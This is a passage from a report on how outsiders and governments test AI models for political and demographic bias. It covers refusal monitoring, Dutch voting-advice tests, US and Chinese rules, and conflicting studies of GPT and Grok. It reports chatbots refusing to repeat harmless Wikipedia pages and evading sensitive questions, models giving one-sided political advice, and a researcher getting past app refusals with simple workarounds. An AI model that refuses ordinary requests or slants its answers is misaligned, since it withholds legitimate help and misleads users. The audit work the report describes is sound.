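The size of the audit makes these averages precise, but the scores don't measure how often a name would change an employer's or a bank's decision. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.005, a score of 0.205 would also give Sweden a bias score of 1, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences, so they might not resemble real text. Elbouanani and colleagues checked this against news articles, social media posts and other real material, and found strong correlations, mostly above 0.8.

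The audit, the largest of these comparisons, also has no results for the most popular chatbots. It tested open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Aya families. It didn't test GPT or Gemini because billions of paid queries would have cost too much.

### Changes between audits

All these studies describe models at a particular time, and the models keep changing. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026), both of the University of Pennsylvania, argue that one-off audits are not enough because language models have four properties:

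- **Dynamic:** Answers vary at random, and companies also change models and system prompts, sometimes without an announcement.
- **Ephemeral:** Many answers disappear when the user closes the page, and nobody can go back and ask last month's model a new question.
- **Embedded:** A model runs inside a larger product, with filters and other software that affect what the user sees.
- **Personalized:** Chatbots increasingly remember a user's job, location and earlier conversations, so two people may get different answers to the same question.

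Metaxa and Engler want researchers to ask the models the same questions every day or every week and keep the answers. Suppose ChatGPT gives a voter a wrong answer about whether she can vote in her state's primary. Without such a record, a researcher who hears about this a month later may get the right answer and have no way to find out how many other voters got the wrong one.

Metaxa, Dai and colleagues built such a system, AI Watchman. Every two weeks it prompts models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues, and records which pages they refuse. In the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. DeepSeek refused about 31 per cent of requests on subjects sensitive in China.

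The system also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent, while GPT-5's did not rise. In the week of 2 September, as Texas legislators were passing a bill against abortion medication, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent. They returned to normal a week later.

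These percentages are based on few pages. The rise to 20 per cent on abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The rise on Israel was probably from about two pages to six, since the researchers collected at most ten pages per topic. AI Watchman also sends each page only once per round. To check whether chance explained the abortion result, Dai and colleagues sent several pages another 100 times each to GPT-4.1, whose refusals had also risen. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the main abortion page 88 times and avoided repeating it the other 12. It never refused a control page about skilled workers. A real change is therefore likely, at least for GPT-4.1.

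The repeated requests also showed that a single response can be unrepresentative. GPT-4.1 had previously repeated the page on anti-abortion movements, but it refused 75 of the 100 new requests. Metaxa and Engler now recommend repeating every prompt 15 to 25 times, which would raise AI Watchman's costs from about $11,000–14,000 a year to at least $170,000.

Even with enough repeats, AI Watchman could not show why the refusals rose. OpenAI may have changed its policy because of the news, but an unrelated update could have had the same effect. Coincidence is also plausible because the system follows 52 categories on several models. Most of those categories are often in the news, so some rises will happen near a relevant event by chance. Only OpenAI's internal records could show the cause. Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about it, and present the results as leads for researchers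 and journalists to follow up.

Regular monitoring handles the first two of the four properties better than the other two. AI Watchman queries the models through their APIs, without a user's memory or history. It can't query ChatGPT itself, so it estimates what a ChatGPT user would see by combining the model's answers with the results of OpenAI's separate content filter. Its refusal rate also leaves out answers that avoid a request without openly refusing it. For example, when Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek in April 2025 to repeat text about Taiwan, it instead stated that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China".

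### Support from left and right

People with different political views have called for outside scrutiny. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, argued that leaving political neutrality to developers is not enough and called for independent organisations to monitor models continuously. Metaxa and Engler made much the same demand 19 months later, in an article that also describes a Trump administration order on AI procurement as "misguided and harmful".

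The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, asks Congress in *AI Transparency* to make leading developers publish their evaluation methods and their results on ideological neutrality. Companies would still do the testing, but outsiders could compare the results and look for gaps.

These groups would probably disagree about what to do with the results. Rozado wants AI systems to avoid taking sides on lawful questions of value that divide the parties. Metaxa and Engler doubt that neutrality is good for the public, because they believe misinformation is more common on the right. They also cite research suggesting that training a model to be truthful can make it lean left. If a monitor found that a model leaned left, Rozado would want it corrected, while Metaxa and Engler might first ask whether the model was being accurate.

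### Slant, coverage and realism

A developer could reply that outsiders have their own biases, and that they choose the questions and the people who judge the answers. In the audit of agents, 45 per cent of the participants called themselves liberal or very liberal and 23 per cent conservative or very conservative. Hall discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters, and Meta competes with the companies in his ranking. Metaxa and Engler ask for funding for the kind of monitoring Metaxa does.

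Outsiders also contradict each other. Rozado combined four methods to rank 20 chatbots and found xAI's Grok the second least biased and two versions of Google's Gemini the most biased. A few months later, Hall's participants saw Google's models as the least slanted and xAI's as the second most slanted. The studies tested different versions of the models, but that is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. Rozado accepts that critics can object to any method and that a different combination might give another ranking.

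Outsiders can check each other's work if they publish their materials. Elbouanani and colleagues released their sentences and code, and Dai and colleagues released their Wikipedia texts. A conservative who distrusts a university's choice of topics can rerun the test with other topics. Nobody outside a company can rerun an evaluation that the company keeps private.

Outsiders also draw complaints for testing mostly famous models. Focusing on them is a sensible use of a small budget, since a slant in ChatGPT affects more people than the same slant in an obscure model. Dai and colleagues chose OpenAI partly because ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot. Elbouanani and colleagues covered some lesser-known models, but only because anyone can download and run them without paying for each query.

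The developers' best objection is that outsiders may test behavior that users never see. OpenAI says its political test mirrors real-world use. Few people ask a chatbot to recite a Wikipedia page or to pretend to be a Native American at a fishing tournament. Outsiders can make their questions more realistic. Hall's team, for example, added some questions that survey participants said they would ask. But only developers have real conversations to compare the questions with.

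Artificial tests do have the advantage of isolating the cause. In real conversations about Sweden and Algeria, the questions differ as well as the countries. The people a biased model harms may also never use it themselves. If a bank's software reads a healthy earnings report but rates the company high risk because of its name, the company may learn only that the bank refused the loan.

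## The case for government testing

A supervisor with the right legal powers can order a bank to hand over its software's documentation, training data and a record of past decisions, then look for the cause of a bias as well as the bias itself. A company that suspects the software of scoring it lower because of its name cannot force the bank to disclose this material, and neither can a newspaper.

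Governments can also set one standard. Rozado's ranking of Google's and xAI's chatbots was nearly the reverse of the ranking by Hall's team, so each company can quote the one that favors it. A government can take that choice away by picking a single test for every company that sells to it or in its territory. It can also act on a bad score, by canceling a contract as a buyer, or by fining the company or taking its product off the market as a regulator. Researchers can publish the score and hope that it embarrasses the company.

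Governments have so far used these powers to address bias much less than one would expect from the argument, whether in testing models, buying them or regulating the market.

### Face recognition at NIST

The best example of a government test is *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka, which NIST published in December 2019. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. No university could have assembled this collection of police mugshots and photographs from visa and immigration applications and border crossings.

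Gender Shades tested whether software could tell a person's sex, while NIST tested whether it could identify the person. A false positive is when the software decides that photographs of two different people show the same person. In one-to-one matching, the kind that unlocks a phone or checks a passport, many algorithms produced between 10 and 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. If an algorithm wrongly matches one pair in 10,000 among white men, a hundredfold difference means it wrongly matches one pair in 100 in the other group. False negatives, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three.

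When the algorithms searched a large database for a face, as police do, African American women had the highest rate of false positives. But a few of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable difference between groups, and some algorithms from Asian developers had no large gap between East Asian and white faces. A police force could therefore see that the gap was avoidable and which products lacked it.

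NIST could not compel developers to submit their software, and Amazon, whose product had done worst in Raji and Buolamwini's audit, did not take part. NIST also did not set a pass mark. NIST's influence comes from buyers who read the results and from the quality of the test, which it runs on its own computers with photographs that developers never see. The programme continues as the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, which reports separate error rates for people of different sexes, ages and regions of birth.

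This approach is hard to apply to chatbots because face recognition has a right answer: two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Before a government can test a chatbot for political bias, it has to decide what a fair answer looks like.

### Dutch voters and four chatbots

Eight days before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat as sources of voting advice. It had found a way to compare the chatbots' advice with something like a right answer, even though the subject was political.

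Many Dutch voters use the online voting aids StemWijzer and Kieskompas, which compare a voter's responses to about 30 policy statements with the parties' positions. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, used these statements to build profiles of invented voters, each of which fitted one party (*Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, 2026). It then asked the chatbots for the three best parties for each profile and checked whether the advice matched the party behind it. For example, a chatbot should rank the Christian Democrats (CDA) first for a voter who shares all their positions.

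Accounts of the test's size differ. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) put it at about 1,500 profiles. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reported 200 per party in parliament, which would total 3,000 for 15 parties.

The chatbots mostly failed. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that they ranked either Geert Wilders' far-right Party for Freedom (PVV) or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56 per cent of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80 per cent. *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (DutchNews.nl, 2025) puts the split at about 30 per cent for the PVV and 25 per cent for GroenLinks-PvdA. If each of 15 parties had the same number of voter profiles, a perfect adviser would have ranked one of those two first in only about 13 per cent of cases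 (2/15). The CDA, the farmers' party BBB and two other parties almost never came first, even for profiles that matched them exactly.

The authority calls this a vacuum-cleaner effect, in which one party on each side draws in the voters around it. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot may pick the party that seems a safe choice for a given side and fail to distinguish between parties with similar views. Popularity doesn't fully explain the results, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with less press coverage, surprisingly often.

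A chatbot company could object that the comparison is partly circular. The authority built the profiles from the voting aids' own statements, so the aids were bound to do well, and 30 statements cannot cover everything a voter cares about. Someone who also asked which party was likely to govern, or which leader was competent, might reasonably get different advice. But this does not excuse a chatbot that is given a list of the CDA's own positions and almost never suggests the CDA.

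The test needed no legal powers, since anyone can open ChatGPT and ask it how to vote. Van der Burgt conceded that neither his agency nor journalists could work out why the chatbots gave a particular answer. A university could have obtained the same results. The authority's official standing, however, helped get the warning into the national and foreign press while voters could still use it.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had less success with the companies. It asked them to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but reported in February 2026 that the safeguards they had announced often did not work. It then tested five chatbots before that year's municipal elections, according to a blog post by the company Beeble. Fewer than 1 per cent of the recommendations named a specific local party, although such parties win many of the votes in Dutch towns. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer,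 the lower house of parliament, the government promised only to examine whether the state could and should help keep AI voting aids reliable.

### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests advanced models for the US government. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison mainly covered ability, cost and security, but CAISI also measured how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's version of events. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" party narratives as the American models.

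The ratio sounds worse than the rates behind it. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives figures for V3.1, the newest of the three DeepSeek models. On sensitive subjects, 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese answers agreed with misleading party talking points, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the American models. The English rate is about twice that of its rivals, but it still leaves at least 95 per cent of V3.1's English answers free of such agreement.

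The gap between languages was even wider for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An English-only test would have missed most of the problem. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, so the rise from 12 to 26 per cent does not show that the two companies differ.

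The officials who oversee CAISI had an obvious interest in these results. The White House's AI Action Plan directs the centre to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates". CAISI included American models only as a baseline for measuring Chinese propaganda, so the scores don't measure how often those models repeat Washington's talking points.

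Private tests still support the general finding. The university team behind AI Watchman also found that DeepSeek often refused to answer on subjects sensitive in China. The German AI company Aleph Alpha tested Chinese models on 967 sensitive topics in September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers only 17 to 41 per cent of the time. The rest of the time they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Aleph Alpha's figures look much worse than CAISI's partly because Aleph Alpha counts evasions and refusals against a model, while CAISI counts agreement with the party.

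Some Chinese models, however, criticised Beijing freely in a test described in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026). The American evaluation company Vals AI put hundreds of sensitive questions about China to Chinese, American and other models in several languages. When it asked GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, whether China violates human rights, the model's answer began with "Yes" and cited extensive documentation by the United Nations and others.

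CAISI has since given political content less attention. According to NIST, its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 covered five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. NIST gives the scope of CAISI's report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as capabilities, security and safeguards. A buyer who wants to know how the newer Chinese models handle Taiwan or Tiananmen will have to rely mainly on private tests like Ozerov's.

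### What Washington asks of its suppliers

A government that buys AI can ask for evidence in the contract, without a new law. In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), better known as M-26-04, turned the order into instructions for federal agencies. It requires language models to meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means accurate answers to factual questions and honesty about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

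Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for some documents, and may ask for others if the planned use calls for them:

| Agencies must request | Agencies may also request |
|---|---|
| The acceptable use policy | Results and methods of the vendor's own bias evaluations, such as paired political prompts |
| A model, system or data card | Benchmark scores for bias, honesty and accuracy |
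| Guides for users | System prompts and the kinds of output that filters block |
| A way for users to report answers that violate the principles | Changes made to comply with another government's rules |

Under the memo, agencies may ask for a vendor's bias results but don't have to. An agency that asks only for the minimum gets a system card, and developers' release reports contained little on bias in most of the quarters Reuel and colleagues studied. An official could therefore follow the memo and buy a model without seeing any figure for its political bias.

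Agencies should also avoid, "where practicable", making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. They should make the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. They need to add these terms to older contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending the contract. National security systems are exempt, although the memo encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

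Merve Hickok, who heads the non-profit Center for AI and Digital Policy, considers this far too weak. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) welcomes the memo's aims but objects that it lets vendors evaluate themselves. Companies can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, many of which the AI industry developed. An earlier procurement memo, M-25-22, required independent evaluation of AI systems, but M-26-04 does not repeat the requirement. Complaints also go to the vendor, which decides whether to change anything.

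Hickok's main example is Grok. Her organisation and others had warned the administration that xAI's model had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust deniers' talking points. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Yet federal agencies kept using Grok, and the Defense Department offered it on a platform that more than 3 million people can access. xAI's 18-month contract began in September 2025, so unless it is amended earlier, it could run on its old terms until about March 2027. Hickok also points out that the model card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

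Hickok campaigns on this issue, and a defender of the memo could answer that M-26-04 states that it complements M-25-22, so the older requirement may still apply. The memo also doesn't forbid agencies from running their own tests. But an agency that isn't required to test will often accept the vendor's figures, especially when the model costs very little, as xAI's did at 42 cents per agency.

### Cost, trade secrets and free speech

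Industry's first objection to stricter checks is that they cost too much and burden the wrong companies. Many agencies buy AI through a reseller or as part of a larger product, and the seller may have no control over the model. In August 2026, a trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, argued that such contractors cannot "guarantee model neutrality". It was commenting on draft purchasing rules from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir went further and asked the GSA to withdraw the rules.

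This is a fair complaint about who should be liable, but a weak argument against testing. The government could test each model once and share the result among all the agencies that use it. A full run of Anthropic's public prompts needs only 2,700 answers, and AI Watchman runs on a university team's budget. Hickok says she interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals, the people who would have to do the extra paperwork, and all of them wanted robust, independent evaluations before deployment.

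Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold weights and training data than to refuse a test, because a paired-prompt test reveals nothing that an ordinary customer could not see. Hickok goes further, arguing that vendors should not be able to use trade secrecy to block a critical assessment when a public service can affect people's rights. M-26-04 leaves agencies some room to agree with her, since its phrase "where practicable" stops short of a ban.

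The free-speech objection is more serious. If officials grade a model's opinions and can cancel a contract over the grade, they can pressure the developer to change what the model tells everyone, because the developer may not want to maintain separate versions for the government and the public. Self-evaluation at least lets the developer define neutrality.

### The GSA clause of October 2026

The GSA tried to meet some of these objections in its final text. It issued the clause as a deviation from its own purchasing rules, which let contracting officers use it at once, before a formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on building in partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead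 use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective and to have it acknowledge uncertainty.

The government reserves the right to run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It can also suspend a model at any time, a broader power than in the June draft, which allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the problem. A contractor must notify the government within seven calendar days of a material change that materially increases bias in the model's output.

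The right to test partly answers Hickok's criticism, because an agency no longer has to depend on the vendor's results. But it doesn't require anyone to run a test or publish the results. The seven-day notice depends on the contractor's own testing, so a company that doesn't measure bias after each update will have nothing to report. People could also easily disagree about what counts as "material". A fall from 97 to 94 per cent on an even-handedness test, for example, doubles the share of failed pairs, but Anthropic regards models three points apart as similar.

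Civil-liberties groups were only partly relieved. Corynne McSherry, the legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, that she wants the government to evaluate models for bias. But she worries that "unsolicited ideological content" could mean different things to different people and give officials a way to reject a company whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks that an official could still use the clause to coerce a vendor, but that the shorter version leaves less opportunity to do so. Contractors must still provide documents on the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles.

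A published test would reduce the danger that McSherry describes. If the GSA announced its questions and pass mark in advance, a vendor could show that an official had rejected a model that met the standard. The vendor would have little evidence of this if the test were secret or improvised.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, which applies beyond public purchasing, classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including software that selects job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or decides who gets public benefits. Article 10 requires suppliers of these systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system. Under strict conditions, suppliers may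 process sensitive data to look for bias, such as the ethnicity data they need to calculate a fairness gap between ethnic groups.

The Dutch authority Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says that a supplier of hiring software must be able to show that the system helps to select the most suitable candidate, that it does not discriminate, and how it reached its assessment of a particular applicant. It adds that checking each tool separately is not enough. One tool might write the advertisement, another sort the applications and a third score the video interviews, so an employer has to make sure that the whole procedure is fair.

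Under the EU's AI Act, suppliers usually do the first check themselves. Suppliers of hiring, credit and education systems assess their own compliance, write the documentation and declare that the product meets the Act's requirements. Some biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, need an outside assessor if the supplier has not fully applied official European standards. New York City, by contrast, requires employers to get a bias audit of automated hiring tools from an independent auditor.

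National market surveillance authorities come in afterwards, and on paper they have access that no other outside tester has. They can demand the documentation and data sets behind a high-risk system and, in some circumstances, its source code. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask for a technical test if they cannot tell from the documents whether a system discriminates. A supplier that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

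None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and a year later for AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, rejected applicants in Europe have to rely on existing anti-discrimination and data protection laws.

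The case for the delay is that suppliers had no agreed way to comply. In February 2026, the Dutch authority Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported that of about ten expected technical standards, only the one on quality management was far enough along for public consultation that autumn. Many member states, including the Netherlands, had also badly missed their deadlines for setting up supervision. The authority still opposed a pause because it expected one to make suppliers feel less urgency about preparing. It had a stake as one of the future supervisors, but its complaint was partly about its own government.

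The Act may never apply to the chatbots in the Dutch test. Its high-risk list includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. The Dutch authority wants AI that gives voting advice to meet the high-risk requirements, but OpenAI or Google could argue that they built a general assistant and didn't intend it as a voting aid.

### Governments with a stake in the result

The main objection to government testing is that governments have a stake in the results. China is an extreme example. Its 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a state security review, according to IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026), which summarises an article in East Asia Forum. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* adds that developers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and register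 with the internet regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered.

The Chinese system has all the features cited in the case for government testing. The state can compel access, it applies one standard to every company, and it can keep a product off the market. The result is the slant that CAISI and Aleph Alpha measured. The rules also cap excessive refusals at 5 per cent, but CEIAS notes that a model can stay under the cap and still refuse harmless questions close to a forbidden subject.

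The American cases are milder, and they involve administrations of both parties. In a 2024 memo, the Biden administration told agencies to assess how certain AI systems affected equity and to mitigate "algorithmic discrimination". Conservatives saw a political programme in such language. The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025, and in an executive order that July it called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" a destructive ideology that AI models should not promote. A vendor who adjusted a model in 2024 to treat groups more equally might have had to argue a year later that the change was not ideological. If Hickok is right about Grok, the administration has not applied its own standard to a company whose owner, Elon Musk, had recently worked for it.

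A government's political interest in a result does not make it false. CAISI's finding about Chinese models suited the White House, but a university team and a German company found much the same tendency with different questions. The Dutch authority is independent of ministers and had no obvious favourite, since its test showed the chatbots over-recommending two parties on opposite sides. NIST's face recognition study used photographs from police and border agencies, and its results embarrassed those agencies' suppliers. Official tests deserve the most suspicion when the officials who want a particular answer also define bias, keep the questions secret and decide the penalty. China's system comes close to this, and the GSA's clause would allow an agency to move towards it.

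A single government standard also applies only within that government's jurisdiction. One of the optional items in M-26-04 is a list of changes that a vendor made to comply with a foreign government's rules. It is sensible to request that list for a Chinese model trained to avoid discussing Tiananmen, but the item applies equally to an American hiring model that its developer rebalanced to satisfy Article 10. The first of the EU's postponed duties begin on 2 December 2027, and M-26-04 expires nine days later unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it.

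## How the choice of test changes the result

An American agency and a European regulator could test the same hiring model and reach opposite verdicts because they define bias differently. Researchers who test chatbots for political bias also get conflicting results. In 2026, American journalists found that OpenAI's GPT argued almost entirely for the left, while a Swedish team found that it wrote more balanced texts than any of its rivals. The two groups gave GPT different tasks and counted different things in its answers, and neither made an obvious mistake.

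### Four political tests from 2026

In June, the Washington Post tested the models behind several chatbots with the questions that Hall, Westwood and Grimmer had written for their study of perceived slant. It limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter sorted the answers by hand into those with a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both, whereas Hall's team had asked the public to judge them.

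According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. It endorsed single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and the abolition of the electoral college. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides more than 90 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 57 per cent of the time, and its other answers were all left-leaning. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

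OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic said that Claude normally has more room for context. With a limit of 30 words, a model that would have given the other side in its third sentence never gets that far. But every model had the same limit, and Gemini usually fitted both sides into it, so the limit can't explain why Gemini and GPT differed so much. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the Post asked each question five times and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed about the same.

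*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to write texts rather than state opinions. The team, led by Chalmers University of Technology, took 97 policy proposals from Swedish online voting aids, such as adopting the euro or taxing meat, and added ten of its own. It combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, from policy briefs to Instagram captions, and made three versions of each request: one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. This produced 24,717 requests per model, or 148,302 in total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated each text on a five-point scale from purely supportive to purely opposed, with refusals counted separately.

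On the neutral requests, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced or noncommittal on 77 of the 107 issues. The same was true of Gemini on 43 issues, Claude on 31 and Grok on only 9. Grok differed most from the other models on migration, crime and gender. To compare them, the researchers gave each text between +2 points (purely supportive) and −2 (purely opposed) and took the average. When the proposal was a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 purely supportive texts, 1 mostly supportive, 25 neutral, 17 mostly opposed and 20 purely opposed:

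(2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −34/74 = −0.46

The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on the progressive proposal and +0.79 on the conservative one, which was to repeal Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. They tended to support both, probably because they were going along with the wording of the request. Grok scored +1.92 on the repeal and took the conservative side on both proposals, which is better evidence of a political lean than either score on its own.

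On 21 October, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US races for Congress and governor, three times per race. The prompt, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), told them to name one candidate and not to "hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding". Both models could search the web.

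GPT picked the Democrat in 97 per cent of the answers that named a major-party candidate, and Grok picked the Republican in 92 per cent. GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so they were not simply backing the likely winner. The 97 and 92 per cent figures leave out refusals. In *AI也有政黨傾向？*, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) counted 313 refusals among GPT's 1,437 answers in Convovo's public data, and 375 among Grok's 1,437. When refusals are included, GPT recommended the Democrat in 75 per cent of all answers (1,082/1,437) and Grok recommended the Republican in 66 per cent (952/1,437).

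OpenAI replied that Convovo had tested the API with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT itself declines to tell users how to vote. Convovo had also found that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the question, although Parikh later got recommendations from both with simple workarounds. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton study by the Algorithms+Elections Project, supports OpenAI's point. In the last days before the midterms, 160 users in five states asked ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts, and only 2 of the 576 answers about whom to vote for contained an outright recommendation. Convovo's result therefore applies only to software that developers build on the API and whose prompts also demand a recommendation.

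In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl of the University of Copenhagen and two colleagues ran two tests on models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. In the first, the models filled in a Danish candidate test, a voting aid based on politicians' own answers. All the models came out at the centre or left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative. In the second, the researchers invented voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party suited each one. According to *Researchers*, a University of Copenhagen press release about the study, the models recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance far too often, and some never put the Conservatives first.

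The two Danish results don't match. The models over-recommended a party on the right, even though their questionnaire answers were closer to other parties' positions. A model's answers to a questionnaire are therefore a poor guide to the advice it gives.

### How the results can all be true

The results for GPT and Grok look contradictory until the tasks and measures stand next to them:

| Test | Model version | Task | Measure | Result |
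|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | GPT-5.5 | Answer a political question in 30 words | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | 80% |
| Washington Post | Grok 4.3 | Same | One-sided answers, left against right | More left than right |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | GPT Chat Latest (5 May 2026) | Write a text on a Swedish policy proposal | Issues with mostly neutral texts | 77 of 107 |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Grok 4.3 | Same | Same | 9 of 107 |
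| Convovo | GPT-6.1 Sol | Name one candidate, with web search | Democrats among major-party picks | 97% |
| Convovo | Grok 4.7 | Same | Republicans among major-party picks | 92% |
| University of Copenhagen | GPT (version not given) | Fill in a Danish candidate test | Place on the political spectrum | Centre or left of centre |

Some of the variation may come from differences between model versions, since every GPT result is for a different or unnamed version. But the Post and the Swedish team both tested Grok 4.3, which leaned left in the Post's test and stood out as conservative in the Swedish team's. The Post compared Grok's left-leaning answers with its right-leaning ones, while the Swedish team compared Grok with other models. A model can be more conservative than other models and still give more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

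A forced choice also magnifies small preferences. Suppose a model finds the Democrat very slightly better in every race. If it must name one candidate, it will name the Democrat 100 per cent of the time. In a three-paragraph answer, it might give the Democrat 51 per cent of the space, and a reader would call the text balanced. Convovo's 97 per cent is therefore strong evidence of the direction and consistency of GPT's lean, but almost no evidence of its strength.

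Grok answered very differently when Convovo repeated the test with web search turned off and the candidates' names and parties in the prompt. It refused all three times it was asked in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. In an earlier trial of 30 races, GPT still picked the Democrat in 24, and Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. Parikh concludes that GPT's lean is in its weights and that Grok's comes from what it searches for and reads. He is probably right about GPT, but the evidence on Grok is less clear, because Convovo turned off search and changed the prompt at the same time, and because every request to Grok included about 1,240 extra tokens (short pieces of text) that the researchers could not read.

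The question may also affect which sources a model retrieves. In Convovo's test, a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39 per cent of Grok's answers. But when Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced the sources that five models used for questions about the 2026 Senate races, Grok favoured the New York Times. Sources can in turn affect the answers. In research that Stanford APARC describes, five models overwhelmingly sent left-leaning voters to the Japanese Communist Party in Japan's February 2026 election, and the researchers attribute this to the information the models could reach.

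### Political quizzes and forced answers

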